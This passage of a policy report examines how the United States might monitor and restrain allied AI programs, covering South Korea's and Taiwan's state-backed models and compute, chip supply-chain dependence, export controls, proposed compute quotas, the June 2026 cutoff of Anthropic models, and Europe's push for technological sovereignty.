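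Other allied leaders' phones may have been more useful, since the memo covers only one batch of numbers. But the damage did not depend on how much the NSA had learned. Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, called off a state visit to Washington after reports that the NSA had spied on her, and in December her government chose a Swedish fighter jet over Boeing's in a deal worth about $4.5 billion. Some Brazilian officials blamed the spying for Boeing's loss, although the Swedish offer was also better on price and technology sharing. In 2015 the EU's highest court struck down an agreement that thousands of companies had used to send Europeans' personal data to the United States, partly because of what the documents revealed.

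Germany's parliament opened an inquiry in 2014, and the government decided to end a contract with the American telephone company Verizon. That July, Germany told the CIA's station chief in Berlin to leave after investigators identified two officials they suspected of spying for the United States. A court later sentenced one of them, a BND employee, to eight years in prison. His case is probably the closest recent guide to what would happen if an ally caught an American agent in a government AI laboratory.

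None of these countries broke with the United States, which suggests that allies tolerate a good deal of spying as long as they need each other. Obama promised in January 2014 not to monitor the leaders of close allies without a compelling national security reason. German intelligence kept working with the NSA, and the parliamentary inquiry revealed that the BND had spied on friendly governments too. In 2021 the Danish broadcaster DR reported that Denmark's military intelligence service had helped the NSA eavesdrop on Merkel and other European politicians.

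These two cases are a poor sample because successful operations stay secret. Still, they suggest that the value of the intelligence an operation collects has little relation to the diplomatic damage caused by its exposure. Crypto AG provided a huge amount of intelligence and caused modest diplomatic damage, while the monitoring of leaders' phones seems to have provided much less and caused an immediate crisis.

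Spying on an allied AI laboratory would also raise the suspicion that the United States was stealing research for its own companies. That suspicion was largely absent in Taiwan because no American company wanted INER's bomb design, but American AI companies compete with allied ones and could profit from their research. When Brazilian television reported in September 2013 that the NSA had spied on the state oil company Petrobras, the US director of national intelligence denied that the United States stole trade secrets to help its companies, but many Brazilians did not believe him. An ally that found an American spy in its AI laboratory would have even less reason to believe that he was there only to check on safety.

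Rivals have sometimes avoided this problem by agreeing in advance to be watched. Scher notes that arms control treaties from SALT I to New START allowed each side to monitor the other with national technical means and prohibited interference with that monitoring. These provisions covered satellites and sensors rather than recruited spies, but they made surveillance a normal part of the relationship between Washington and Moscow. The United States has no comparable understanding with its allies about AI.

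## South Korea and Taiwan in the AI supply chain

South Korea and Taiwan each have a state-backed AI program that runs on American chips. Both governments once hid their nuclear work, but they publish their AI budgets. The balance of dependence has also changed. In the 1970s neither country supplied anything the American nuclear program needed, but Nvidia now relies on South Korean memory and Taiwanese factories to make its best chips.

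### South Korea's national models

In 2025 the South Korean government began a contest to develop a national AI model that eliminates weaker teams after each round. Its original goal was a model with about 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026). Three teams remain, led by LG AI Research, the mobile operator SK Telecom and the startup Upstage. The science ministry expects to choose two finalists in February 2027.

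In the August round, the ministry eliminated the startup Motif Technologies even though it had the best score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of ability. Motif's score of 47 ranked tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China, according to Lee (2026) in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI*. But expert reviews and user ratings made up 60 of the contest's 100 points, and the ministry thought Motif's model was less useful in practice. The index was worth 25 points; Motif earned 11.9, and the four teams averaged 9.48, as 서 (2026) reported in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*. If the ministry converted index scores to points proportionally, as Motif's figures suggest, the four models averaged about 38 on the index.

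Some of the models are very large, such as SK Telecom's, which has 688 billion parameters, up from 519 billion in its previous version (안 and 서, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지*). Chips have been limited, though the government planned to provide about 1,000 Nvidia B200s in the second half of 2026, up from about 768 in the first.

By October the government was planning a separate, much larger project with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of state investment (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). Of this, 3.9 trillion won would provide 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips, and the rest would buy training data. The state may invest through a new company involving the country's top developers, who would have to match its investment. Officials said the preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April had shown how far competitors had advanced. They want to catch up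 with the leading Chinese open models and also cite national security. The project is expected to start in March 2027.

Nvidia rates a Rubin chip at about 17.5 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so 10,000 of them would match nearly 90,000 H100s. That is far more computing power than the national contest has had, but well short of the largest American clusters.

The frontier project is part of a wider spending plan. President Lee Jae Myung proposed 21.3 trillion won (about $16 billion) for AI, chips and data centers in 2027, in addition to the 4.7 trillion, according to *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’* (Stan, 2026). *AI 3강에 9.4조 쏟는 한국…경쟁국 전략은* (김, 2026) reports that the National Assembly passed a science ministry budget on December 2 with 9.4 trillion won for AI. In October 2025 Nvidia announced plans to supply more than 260,000 chips to South Korea, most of them for Samsung,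 SK Group, Hyundai and Naver.

Korean companies run much of this hardware. In 2025 the government chose Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao to buy and operate chips for a national pool, which began serving researchers and companies in March 2026. An American cloud company would therefore have no records of a model trained there. South Korea also has its own AI chip designers, including Rebellions and FuriosaAI, which works with Upstage. Their chips are mainly for running finished models rather than training large ones, so South Korea still needs Nvidia's. TSMC makes FuriosaAI's chips.

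In June 2026 Washington gave Seoul another reason to want its own models by restricting exports of several advanced American ones, including Anthropic's Mythos 5. About two weeks later it let some "trusted partners" have Mythos 5, according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). By July 1 it had agreed to lift the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, as Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*. On July 16 South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, announced that the country would build its own cybersecurity model by the end of the year. Park (2026), in *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model*, connects the plan to the American restrictions. Seoul had already been developing national models for a year, but a cutoff of a few weeks was enough to speed up its drive for independence.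 Washington would have to consider that effect before using this kind of pressure again.

### Taiwan's public models and compute

Taiwan's public AI program is smaller and has a different purpose. Its open model, TAIDE, is trained on local data to protect the island's language and culture, as 何 (2026) explains in *台灣發展本土AI築數位防線 日本攜輝達建產業專屬模型*. Most of the Chinese text that trains ChatGPT and similar models comes from mainland websites in simplified characters, according to TechNews' summary of a Nikkei Asia report, *日經亞洲：台灣發展本土生成式 AI，對抗中國內容影響* (2026). Taiwan uses traditional characters and worries that these models will spread mainland vocabulary and views. Earlier versions of TAIDE adapted models from Meta and Google, so the project has depended on American technology.

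In July 2026 Taiwan's national computing center opened Nano4, a supercomputer with Nvidia H200 chips, to companies, universities and research institutes. 中央社's *超級電腦晶創26系統Nano4正式營運 開放算力申請* (2026) gives its speed as 81.55 petaflops, or 81.55 × 10^15 operations a second. Supercomputer rankings use high-precision arithmetic, at which one H200 reaches at most about 67 × 10^12 operations a second. On that basis Nano4 needs at least

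81.55 × 10^15 ÷ (67 × 10^12) ≈ 1,200 chips,

and probably has fewer than 2,000, since real machines fall short of their top speed. On the lower-precision arithmetic common in AI training, a machine of that size could exceed a cap of 10^24 operations in six to ten days. It would need about two years to reach 10^26.

Private companies contribute too. The server maker Wistron is donating 2.4 million hours of AI computing in 2026 and supporting an open Taiwanese language model for three years, according to *Wistron backs Taiwan's sovereign AI effort with 2.4 million computing hours* (Lee, 2026). If each hour is for a single chip, the donation equals about 270 chips running all year. A new foundation, TAIONE, plans to spend NT$300 million (about $9 million) of private money over three years on open-source and sovereign AI (Jing, 2026, *TAIONE foundation launches with NT$300 million to build Taiwan's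 open source AI*).

Taiwan's government is raising its technology budget to NT$182.3 billion ($5.7 billion) for 2027, with the largest increase going to sovereign AI computing (Chuang, 2026, *Taiwan unveils four semiconductor pillars for Smart Nation 2.0 plan*). Nothing in these plans looks like a secret attempt to reach the frontier. For now, Taiwan matters to AI monitoring mostly because it makes chips for others.

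### Who depends on whom

An AI chip spends much of its time fetching numbers from memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) speeds this up by stacking memory chips and placing the stacks beside the processor. Only three companies make it in large quantities: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. According to industry estimates for 2025, the two Korean companies had roughly four-fifths of sales, and SK Hynix alone had more than half.

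TSMC makes most of the processors and needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest patterns on a chip. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines. Japanese companies supply other essential equipment and chemicals. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*, a 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an estimate that the inputs to a typical chip may cross borders 70 times or more before the chip reaches a customer.

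The allies could not easily use these positions against Washington. American export law covers many of the goods they make, and ASML makes part of its light source in California. Chips made up about a quarter of South Korea's exports in 2025, so refusing to sell memory to Nvidia would badly hurt South Korea itself. Micron could fill part of the gap, but new memory factories take years to build.

Japan applied a milder form of such pressure in 2019, when it required individual licenses for exports of several chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. According to CSIS, a World Bank analysis found that Japanese companies moved production to subsidiaries in South Korea. Japan had no law that applied to the goods outside its borders, so these moves weakened its controls. If Seoul restricted memory chip exports, Korean manufacturers would have a similar reason to expand abroad, though they would do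 so more slowly because memory factories are harder to move.

Taiwan is an even stranger target for a chip cutoff, since the chips Washington would withhold are made in Taiwanese factories. Washington could still forbid Nvidia to sell them to Taiwanese customers, and TSMC would risk losing its largest customers and its American equipment if it supplied the chips anyway. Taiwan also needs American help against China. It therefore still depends heavily on the United States, but a cutoff would put pressure on the island that makes most of America's AI hardware.

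### How allies joined the controls on China

The United States restricted China's access to AI chips and chipmaking equipment on its own in October 2022. One official told Reuters that the controls would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us". By February 2023 Washington had reportedly reached a deal with Japan and the Netherlands, which announced their plans in March.

Some Japanese officials and business leaders opposed the new export controls because they feared provoking Beijing and hurting companies that relied on Chinese customers, according to Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*. China's ambassador to the Netherlands had already warned in 2022 that his government "won't just swallow" Dutch alignment with Washington. The controls took effect in Japan in July 2023 and in the Netherlands in September. In the meantime, Chinese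 companies stocked up. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, mostly from Japan and the Netherlands, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022.

Neither government needed a new law. Japan used a trade act from 1949 to require licenses for 23 types of equipment, and the Netherlands used an EU regulation that lets member states control unlisted goods for public security. CSIS compares the legal powers as they stood in early 2025:

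| Power | United States | Allies |
|---|---|---|
| Require licenses for particular goods | Yes | Yes, including goods outside international agreements |
| Restrict sales to named companies | Yes, through the Entity List | Narrower lists in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan; only sanctions in the EU |
| Restrict sales by intended use | Yes, including advanced chipmaking | Mostly for weapons of mass destruction and military uses |
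| Stop citizens from helping a foreign chip industry | Yes | Not under export law, though South Korea and Taiwan use other laws |
| Control foreign-made goods | Yes, through the foreign direct product rule | No real equivalent |

In June 2025 Taiwan added the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC to its own restricted list, which no ally had publicly done when CSIS wrote. But the 2023 deal had substantial gaps. Japanese and Dutch citizens could still help Chinese factories in ways that Americans could not, and Japan did not refuse licenses by default.

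Washington was tougher on South Korea. In December 2024 it applied the foreign direct product rule to high-bandwidth memory bound for China, even when a Korean company shipped it from South Korea. It left open a possible exemption if Seoul adopted equivalent controls. The United States thus restricted the sales first and offered Seoul control over its own companies afterward, the reverse of the order it followed with Japan.

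CSIS concludes that allies lagged behind partly because they lacked legal authority, but that enforcement capacity and willingness also mattered. The bargain shows that Washington can get significant concessions from allies that control parts of the supply chain, but those concessions may be late and incomplete. Park adds that the burden falls unevenly. Washington asked allies to give up Chinese customers while it argued internally over whether Nvidia should keep selling to China.

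These controls also covered sales to a rival that Japan and the Netherlands had their own reasons to distrust. Allies would probably resist more if Washington asked them to limit their own AI, because the request would treat them as the danger. This is an inference, since Washington has not made such a demand.

### Remote access to data centers

In *Redefining National Security Governance through Access and Compute*, a July 2026 Korea Economic Institute paper, Kim finds that neither American nor South Korean export law treats remote access to computing power as a separate category. Export law in both countries still focuses on whether someone has handed over goods or disclosed technical information. By contrast, privacy law in South Korea and the EU already counts data as having crossed a border if someone abroad can view it.

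Kim gives the example of a South Korean engineer who sends commands to chips in an American data center. It is unclear whether this counts as a transfer of strategic technology under Korean law, and the two countries may treat the same act differently. American rules cover some access, such as giving a foreigner a password that unlocks controlled technical data, but they do not clearly cover the use of computing power by itself. Since Kim wrote, the November 2026 rule has closed part of this gap for Chinese customers, but not for allies.

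Kim proposes a compute quota, which would control the total computing an organization uses over time. Counting chips would not distinguish an organization that runs 100 H100s for two days from one that runs the same number for six months. At half the chips' top speed, the first would perform about 1.7 × 10^22 operations and the second about 1.6 × 10^24, enough to cross the lowest cap discussed earlier.

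Allies would get higher quotas than other countries. Data centers would check each user's identity and purpose, log the computing power used, and automatically block access once the user reaches the quota. Kim suggests the two governments start with a joint working group on logs and monitoring, then try quotas in a few risky areas, such as training models for military use. Kim acknowledges that computing power is a poor guide to risk where data or skilled people matter more.

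The proposal would let Washington monitor South Korean computing without spies or American operators. It would need Seoul's consent, so it resembles treaty verification between allies more than the methods Washington used in the 1970s.

### If Seoul exceeded a compute cap

Suppose South Korea and the United States have both agreed to a cap of 10^26 operations per training run. Seoul then secretly trains a larger model for its military on the 10,000 Rubin chips it plans to acquire, in a data center that a Korean company runs. At half speed, the chips would reach the cap in

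10^26 ÷ (10,000 × 8.75 × 10^15) ≈ 1.1 × 10^6 seconds, or about 13 days.

The cluster is in the national budget, so its existence would be public, but one forbidden run would be hard to notice among the legal ones. The site would need perhaps 30 to 40 megawatts, and a satellite image would look the same whether the run was legal or forbidden. Nvidia would know about the sale but might not know about the run. The first to notice would be the Korean operator's engineers, the researchers and perhaps the companies that had invested alongside the state.

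One of those companies, SK Telecom, could have a strong reason to object. It is a contender for the national model, and its parent, SK Group, also controls SK Hynix, a major supplier of memory to Nvidia. If SK Telecom joined the frontier project and learned of the violation, SK Group would have to consider how an American response could hurt its memory business. SK Group might warn the South Korean government against going ahead, but it is unclear whether anyone there would warn Washington.

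Establishing what Seoul had done would be harder. At half speed the cluster could perform about 2.8 × 10^27 operations a year, 28 times the cap, so owning it would not show whether Seoul had exceeded the cap. Seoul would be very unlikely to publish a secret military model. If it did, outsiders could estimate the computing used in training from a common rule of thumb: six times the number of parameters active at each step, multiplied by the number of word fragments in the training data. A model with 500 billion active parameters and 35 trillion fragments would come to about 10^26 operations.

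South Korea's own oversight bodies might not help Washington. The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, excludes national defense and security uses, according to CSIS's *AI Security Strategy and South Korea's Challenges*. The country's AI safety institute had only 14 staff when CSIS wrote in 2025. The National Intelligence Service, which coordinates AI security, could be one of the model's users. Washington would probably need evidence from a researcher, an official or the operator's logs to make its case.

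An agreed cap would make it easier to decide whether Seoul had broken a rule than it was in 1975, when Washington objected to a plant the NPT allowed. Seoul could still argue about what counts as a single run or claim an exception for defense. Other parties to the cap could object too, and so could the National Assembly if it found out. Tran (2026) argues in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that countries such as South Korea can gain influence by auditing and certifying AI when the great powers cannot check each other's claims. Seoul would lose much of its appeal in that role if it were caught breaking its own commitment.

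Making Seoul stop would be the hardest part for Washington. A 13-day run could finish before American officials had agreed on a response, and the installed chips would keep working. The main options would be costly for both sides:

| American measure | Cost to South Korea | Cost to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse further AI chips | Its developers fall behind with each new generation | Lost sales, and allies with more reason to look elsewhere |
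| Cut off American AI models | Companies and cyber defenders lose some of their best tools | Lost customers and stronger support for Korean models |
| Restrict equipment for Korean memory factories | Damage to its largest export industry | Less memory for American AI chips |
| Threaten the security guarantee | Greater danger from North Korea | Weaker deterrence and perhaps a new Korean nuclear program |

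These are inferences from the trade and alliance between the United States and South Korea. In 1975 Washington could threaten to withhold a reactor loan without risking a supply it needed at home. A chip embargo would be riskier, because Seoul could respond by delaying memory exports. Washington would probably start with a limited step, such as withholding the next shipment of chips for the state's cluster while still allowing sales to private buyers. That would pressure the program without immediately threatening the memory trade.

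Even if Seoul agreed to stop, Washington could not be sure that it had deleted every copy of the model. Washington could ask for the operator's records, interviews with the researchers, and limits like those Kim proposes on future runs. These would help catch another large run on the same cluster, but would not reveal a copy of the finished model on a military server elsewhere.

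## Europe's effort to depend less on US technology

The American model restrictions that spurred South Korea to build its own cybersecurity model also affected Europe, which was already trying to rely less on American technology. Twenty-three of the European Union's 27 members belong to NATO. Blancato (2026) writes in *EU Tech Sovereignty Package* that Europe imports over 80% of its digital services, infrastructure and intellectual property, mainly from the United States. European governments are finding it easier to replace American software and cloud companies than American chips, so Washington could lose sources of information about European AI well before it loses its leverage.

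### The prosecutor's email account

Europeans had worried about American spying since at least the NSA disclosures of 2013. In 2025 they also began to worry that the US government could switch off services they relied on.

That February, President Trump authorized sanctions against the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, was the first target. In May, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had canceled Khan's email address, according to court staff, and that he had moved to a Swiss provider (Quell, 2025, *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work*).

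Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had ended or suspended its services to the court, according to Heise's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Microsoft does not dispute that Khan lost his account. It told a British parliamentary committee that it had been in contact with the court throughout and that the court decided who had access, according to *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. Both can be true if the court disconnected Khan to protect everyone else's service. Either way, an official in an allied country lost his email because of an American sanction.

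Other disputes made a wider cutoff easier to imagine. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week. It also threatened to sanction EU officials over the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Canada and Europe need to build a firewall against US tech coercion*. In January 2026 Trump threatened eight NATO members with tariffs unless Denmark agreed to sell Greenland, then backed down within days. According to the Atlantic Council, Europeans were about evenly divided over whether to pull away from American technology companies until the Trump administration's hostility to the EU changed the debate.

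### The model cutoff of June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around Fable's safeguards, but thought the problem was too minor to justify a recall.

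The government based the order on export control law, which had previously dealt with transfers of technology rather than the use of a model, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30. The European Commission first responded that such measures should not discriminate against partners and that the order was another example of why Europe needed technological sovereignty, according to News.at's *EU-Kommission prüft Folgen von KI-Beschränkung für Anthropic* (2026).

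Europe struggled to get access to Mythos even before the order. Anthropic introduced a preview version in April and limited who could use it because it was so good at finding security flaws. According to The Next Web, euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank wanted access because the model had found flaws in systems that European banks used, and no European institution could see the results. Anthropic then agreed to admit ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the June order cut ENISA off, while some early testers, including the American company Cisco, kept the preview version. In September, ENISA was testing Mythos 5 but did not have the newer version 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

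European officials tried to prevent a repeat. At a summit in France that June, leaders of the G7 group of large democracies discussed a plan to give "trusted partners" access to the best American models, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). Later that month the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, reports that the EU received informal assurances that it would not have to copy American export controls, for example on ASML's machines. But Washington refused the EU's main request, which was guaranteed access to American chips and models.

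Reiners thinks Europeans have overestimated the danger. He sees the order as a hasty reaction to the jailbreak and argues that a White House that wanted to coerce allies would have less self-destructive ways to do it. The details support him, since the order also cut off American customers and came with no demands on any ally. The order shows that Washington can cut off a partner's access to models, but it is weak evidence that Washington would do so to discipline one.

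### Model access as leverage

A model cutoff works much faster than a chip embargo because the ally has no copy of the model, while chips it has already installed keep running. According to statements cited in CSIS's *The Transatlantic Tech Clash*, cloud services might continue for at least six months after a cutoff order, which would give diplomats some time. However, Anthropic had to disable Fable abruptly.

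The supplier can also adjust access without ending it. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts that countries will receive different versions of the same American models, with the best reserved for Americans and delayed or limited ones for allies. It compares this to the weaker versions of weapons that the United States has sometimes sold abroad. But an American company can change or withdraw a model it hosts at any time, whereas a fighter jet stays much the same after delivery. Washington may not need a formal order to restrict access. In late June, OpenAI limited the preview of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

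But this kind of pressure has a big weakness as a way to stop an allied AI program, because an ally that loses Fable can still train its own model on its own chips. In Kogan's terms, the cutoff would mostly be punishment rather than denial. It would come closer to denial if AI systems took over much of AI research, as Scher expects, because an allied laboratory without the best American models would then do research more slowly.

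Hosted models could also give Washington information about allied AI work. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse. If engineers at a European laboratory used Fable to write their training code, an American company would hold records of that work for a month. US authorities would still need a legal basis to demand the records, and a secret project would presumably avoid American models, even if that meant using weaker tools. No source examined here proposes using model logs to monitor allies.

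### Europe's cloud rules

The European Commission presented its main response to technological dependence, a package that included the Cloud and AI Development Act, on June 3, nine days before the Anthropic order. The proposed law would speed up permits for data centers and set rules for the cloud services that governments buy. The Commission wants to triple the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026).

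The proposed rules sort cloud services for public-sector data into four levels. Blancato explains how American companies would fare at each:

| Level | Could an American cloud company qualify? |
|---|---|
| 1 | Yes |
| 2 | Possibly, through a "sovereign cloud" with a European majority owner |
| 3 | Only if the Commission granted an exception |
| 4 | No, because the level requires full EU control |

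Only about 1% of public-sector data would fall under level 4, but that would include data on defense, national security and critical infrastructure. A secret government AI project would probably fall under it too. American operators could therefore keep most of their European business but no longer see the work the US government would most want to know about. The levels would not prevent a private European company from training a model on an American cloud.

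The proposal still needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states, and critics disagree about whether it goes too far. Peters (2026), in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, gives an American technology industry group's view that it does. Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, written with Zuzanna Warso, concludes that the law is more likely to preserve the status quo. Blancato's description supports the second view. The Commission left out a "Buy European" requirement to avoid American retaliation, and because member states would enforce the rules, American companies could seek business in the more lenient ones. Faster permits may also help American companies most, since they are already spending heavily on European data centers.

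Some governments are already moving away from American software without waiting for the law. The law firm Steptoe notes that Germany's domestic intelligence agency chose a European alternative to the American data-analysis company Palantir in May. BISI's *European Tech Sovereignty and the Security Risks of Decoupling* reports that the German state of Schleswig-Holstein plans to move about 30,000 public employees off Windows and Microsoft Office, and that Austria's armed forces have replaced Office on 16,000 computers. France is replacing Zoom and Microsoft Teams in government with its own video software, according to *Amid Trump attacks and weaponized sanctions, Europeans look to rely less*. These changes make another case like Khan's less likely, but office software has little to do with training advanced AI.

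### What still runs on American chips

Europe's public AI computers depend on American chips. The largest, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, each roughly as fast as an H100 in AI training. If they all worked on one model at half speed, they would reach 10^26 operations in

10^26 ÷ (24,000 × 10^15) ≈ 4.2 × 10^6 seconds, or about seven weeks.

JUPITER could therefore be used to break the cap in the South Korean example, but the many research groups that share the machine would notice if they lost it for seven weeks.

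The EU also wants to build "AI gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced chips. The Commission received 76 expressions of interest in June 2025, but no construction had begun a year later, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). By December 2025, OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was already running an estimated 100,000 Nvidia GB200s. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the EU has less than 5% of the world's high-performance AI computing power and the United States about 75%. They find that a typical large data center takes 42 months to build in Germany and 24 in the United States.

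Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023, is Europe's best-known developer of large AI models. France has backed it and the cloud company OVHcloud as European champions, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *The path to digital autonomy*. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, so customers can run them on their own computers. ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral in 2025 and became its largest shareholder. In early 2026, the French armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use Mistral's models on French-controlled infrastructure.

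Mistral still needs American hardware. It trained its Mistral Large 3 model, released in December 2025, on about 3,000 Nvidia H200s, and the first phase of its planned computing service near Paris was to use 18,000 newer Nvidia chips. Its investors include Nvidia and several American venture capital firms. These investors may learn about Mistral's finances and plans, but a minority shareholder would not normally see training logs or details of the company's work for the French military. Mistral also trails the leading developers. South Korea's Motif ranked first outside the United States and China in August 2026, so Mistral's best model must have scored lower.

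If the US government wanted to stop Mistral from training a particular model, it could threaten the company's next chip order, but it would have no American cloud operator to ask about work in Mistral's own data center. Capacity's *Washington* (2026) pointed out that the worldwide licensing rule the Commerce Department was then drafting, and has since withdrawn, would have required governments to get American permission before they started building AI infrastructure meant to free them from foreign technology.

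Europe is unlikely to make its own replacement for Nvidia's chips soon. The Commission's proposed Chips Act 2.0 would support a European factory for advanced AI chips, as part of an estimated €120 billion of public and private investment. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) notes that the package's headline sums are mostly targets for raising money. Blancato expects only a modest increase in European chipmaking, which has stayed at 8% to 10% of the world total since the 1990s.

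### Chinese models and Huawei chips

For now, the most capable alternatives to American models are Chinese. Reiners names Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, which he considers comparable to American models and much cheaper to run. The best American models are still some months ahead, but this lead matters less for routine office work than for cybersecurity or research.

These Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. A European ministry could run one on its own computers without telling the developer or any American company, and neither the US nor the Chinese government could switch it off. The ministry would still depend on China for the next version, and no one can yet inspect a model's weights well enough to rule out hidden behavior.

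Chicago Policy Review argues that turning to China would replace dependence on the United States with a deeper dependence that Europe would find harder to contest. The argument is more convincing for Chinese cloud services and chips than for a model that a government has already downloaded. But the downloaded model would probably run on Nvidia chips, so Washington would lose some leverage over models and keep its leverage over hardware.

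An ally that wanted to escape that leverage too could turn to Huawei, whose Ascend chips are China's main alternative to Nvidia's. The chips are already useful for running models, and DeepSeek has adapted some of its models to them, but neither fact shows that a European developer could train a frontier model on them.

Supply is a bigger problem. Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia, and Chinese developers also want them, so Huawei would have few to spare for Europe. Its best chips also use energy less efficiently than Nvidia's, and electricity already costs more in Europe than in the United States or China.

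European law may also make it harder to buy Huawei's Ascend chips. The EU's proposed Cybersecurity Act 2 would restrict Huawei and other Chinese suppliers in 18 sectors, according to IMD, a Swiss business school. The United States has warned that using Ascend chips could violate its export controls, because Huawei probably developed or made them with American technology. A European government that bought them could therefore face a second dispute with Washington.

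### How long the dependence could last

The argument that Europe will remain dependent on US technology rests on how far ahead American companies are. Chicago Policy Review points out that Europe lacks cheap energy, a unified capital market and cloud companies as large as America's, and that it would have to pay for each new generation of models. European governments have behaved as if they accept this argument. Within weeks of the June order, the EU joined Pax Silica without the guarantees it wanted, and ENISA kept asking for Mythos until it got it.

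But Chicago Policy Review also warns that every use of American control strengthens the case for hedging. While European institutions were waiting for Mythos, the French bank BNP Paribas expanded its partnership with Mistral to prepare for AI models with advanced hacking skills, according to Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. Reiners notes that the Trump administration accepted the same logic about China in 2025, when it relaxed controls on Nvidia chips for fear that Chinese customers would switch to Huawei. Park Chung-hee responded similarly to the withdrawal of 20,000 American troops by secretly seeking a means of defense that Washington could not take back, whereas Europe is acting through public laws and budgets.

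Both arguments are partly right because some kinds of dependence are much easier to end than others. A government can switch office software or download an open model within months, and move sensitive data to a European cloud within a few years. Replacing Nvidia would take far longer, if Europe managed it at all. American leverage over large training runs in Europe should therefore last some years, even if Washington uses it clumsily. The leverage from access to American models probably weakens each time Washington uses it, because allies can find substitutes for much of what those models do.

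Washington could slow the search for substitutes by making its conditions for access predictable. Reiners wants it to guarantee Europe access to American AI. Chicago Policy Review proposes telling allies which models they can have and when Washington may withdraw them. In return, allies with the best access would report security incidents, control who uses the models and limit their transfer to others. The proposal does not ask allies to declare their own training runs, but an agreement could add that condition. The EU would not need a new reporting system, because the Commission already receives notices of large training runs under the AI Act and could share them. Those notices would not cover purely military models.

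## What the cases share and how they compare with treaty verification

Monitoring relied partly on leverage and insider sources in most of these cases, but rarely on them alone. The table shows who or what performed each of the five monitoring tasks in each case. The last row is an inference from today's rules and technology, because there is no public case of Washington stopping an allied AI program.

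| Case | Noticing the program | Establishing the facts | Deciding it broke a rule | Making it stop | Confirming the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 1974–1976 | US diplomats and intelligence, a French diplomat | Suppliers' governments, probably insiders | Washington, although the NPT allowed the plant | Washington, with Canada and France | CIA and IAEA, imperfectly |
| South Korea's later experiments | IAEA samples and Seoul's declaration | IAEA inspectors | IAEA, from Seoul's reporting duties | Nobody, since they had already ended | IAEA inspectors |
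| Taiwan, 1966–1988 | Foreign officials and a Taiwanese professor | Inspectors, then Chang | Washington, under the 1977 agreement | Washington | American specialists on site |
| West Germany | Its leaders' own statements | Diplomats | No violation | German leaders, under mixed pressure | European and IAEA inspectors |
| Israel | US intelligence | American visitors, whom Israel misled | Washington, with no agreement to cite | Nobody | Not reached |
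| Pakistan | US intelligence | US intelligence | Washington, from Zia's promises and US law | Nobody | Not reached |
| Unit 8200 | Insiders and journalists | Journalists, then Microsoft's investigators | Microsoft, under its terms of service | Microsoft, for its own services | Nobody |
| Allied AI program today | Chip sellers, satellites, public budgets | Operators and researchers | Nobody, without an agreed rule | Washington, through chips, cloud services and models | No reliable method |

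The United States usually decided for itself that an ally had gone too far, but it rarely gathered the facts without help from other suppliers, inspectors or the ally's own citizens.

Inspection or declaration also played a part in both nuclear successes. Burr thinks South Korea would have had difficulty producing plutonium without IAEA inspectors noticing, although Park may have believed he could bluff his way through. The inspectors did little to bring about the cancellation of the French plant, but their samples and Seoul's own declaration later exposed the small experiments. In Taiwan, inspectors' discoveries led to the 1977 agreement, and in 1988 American specialists oversaw the dismantling of the secret plant. Neither case therefore shows clearly what leverage and insiders can do alone.

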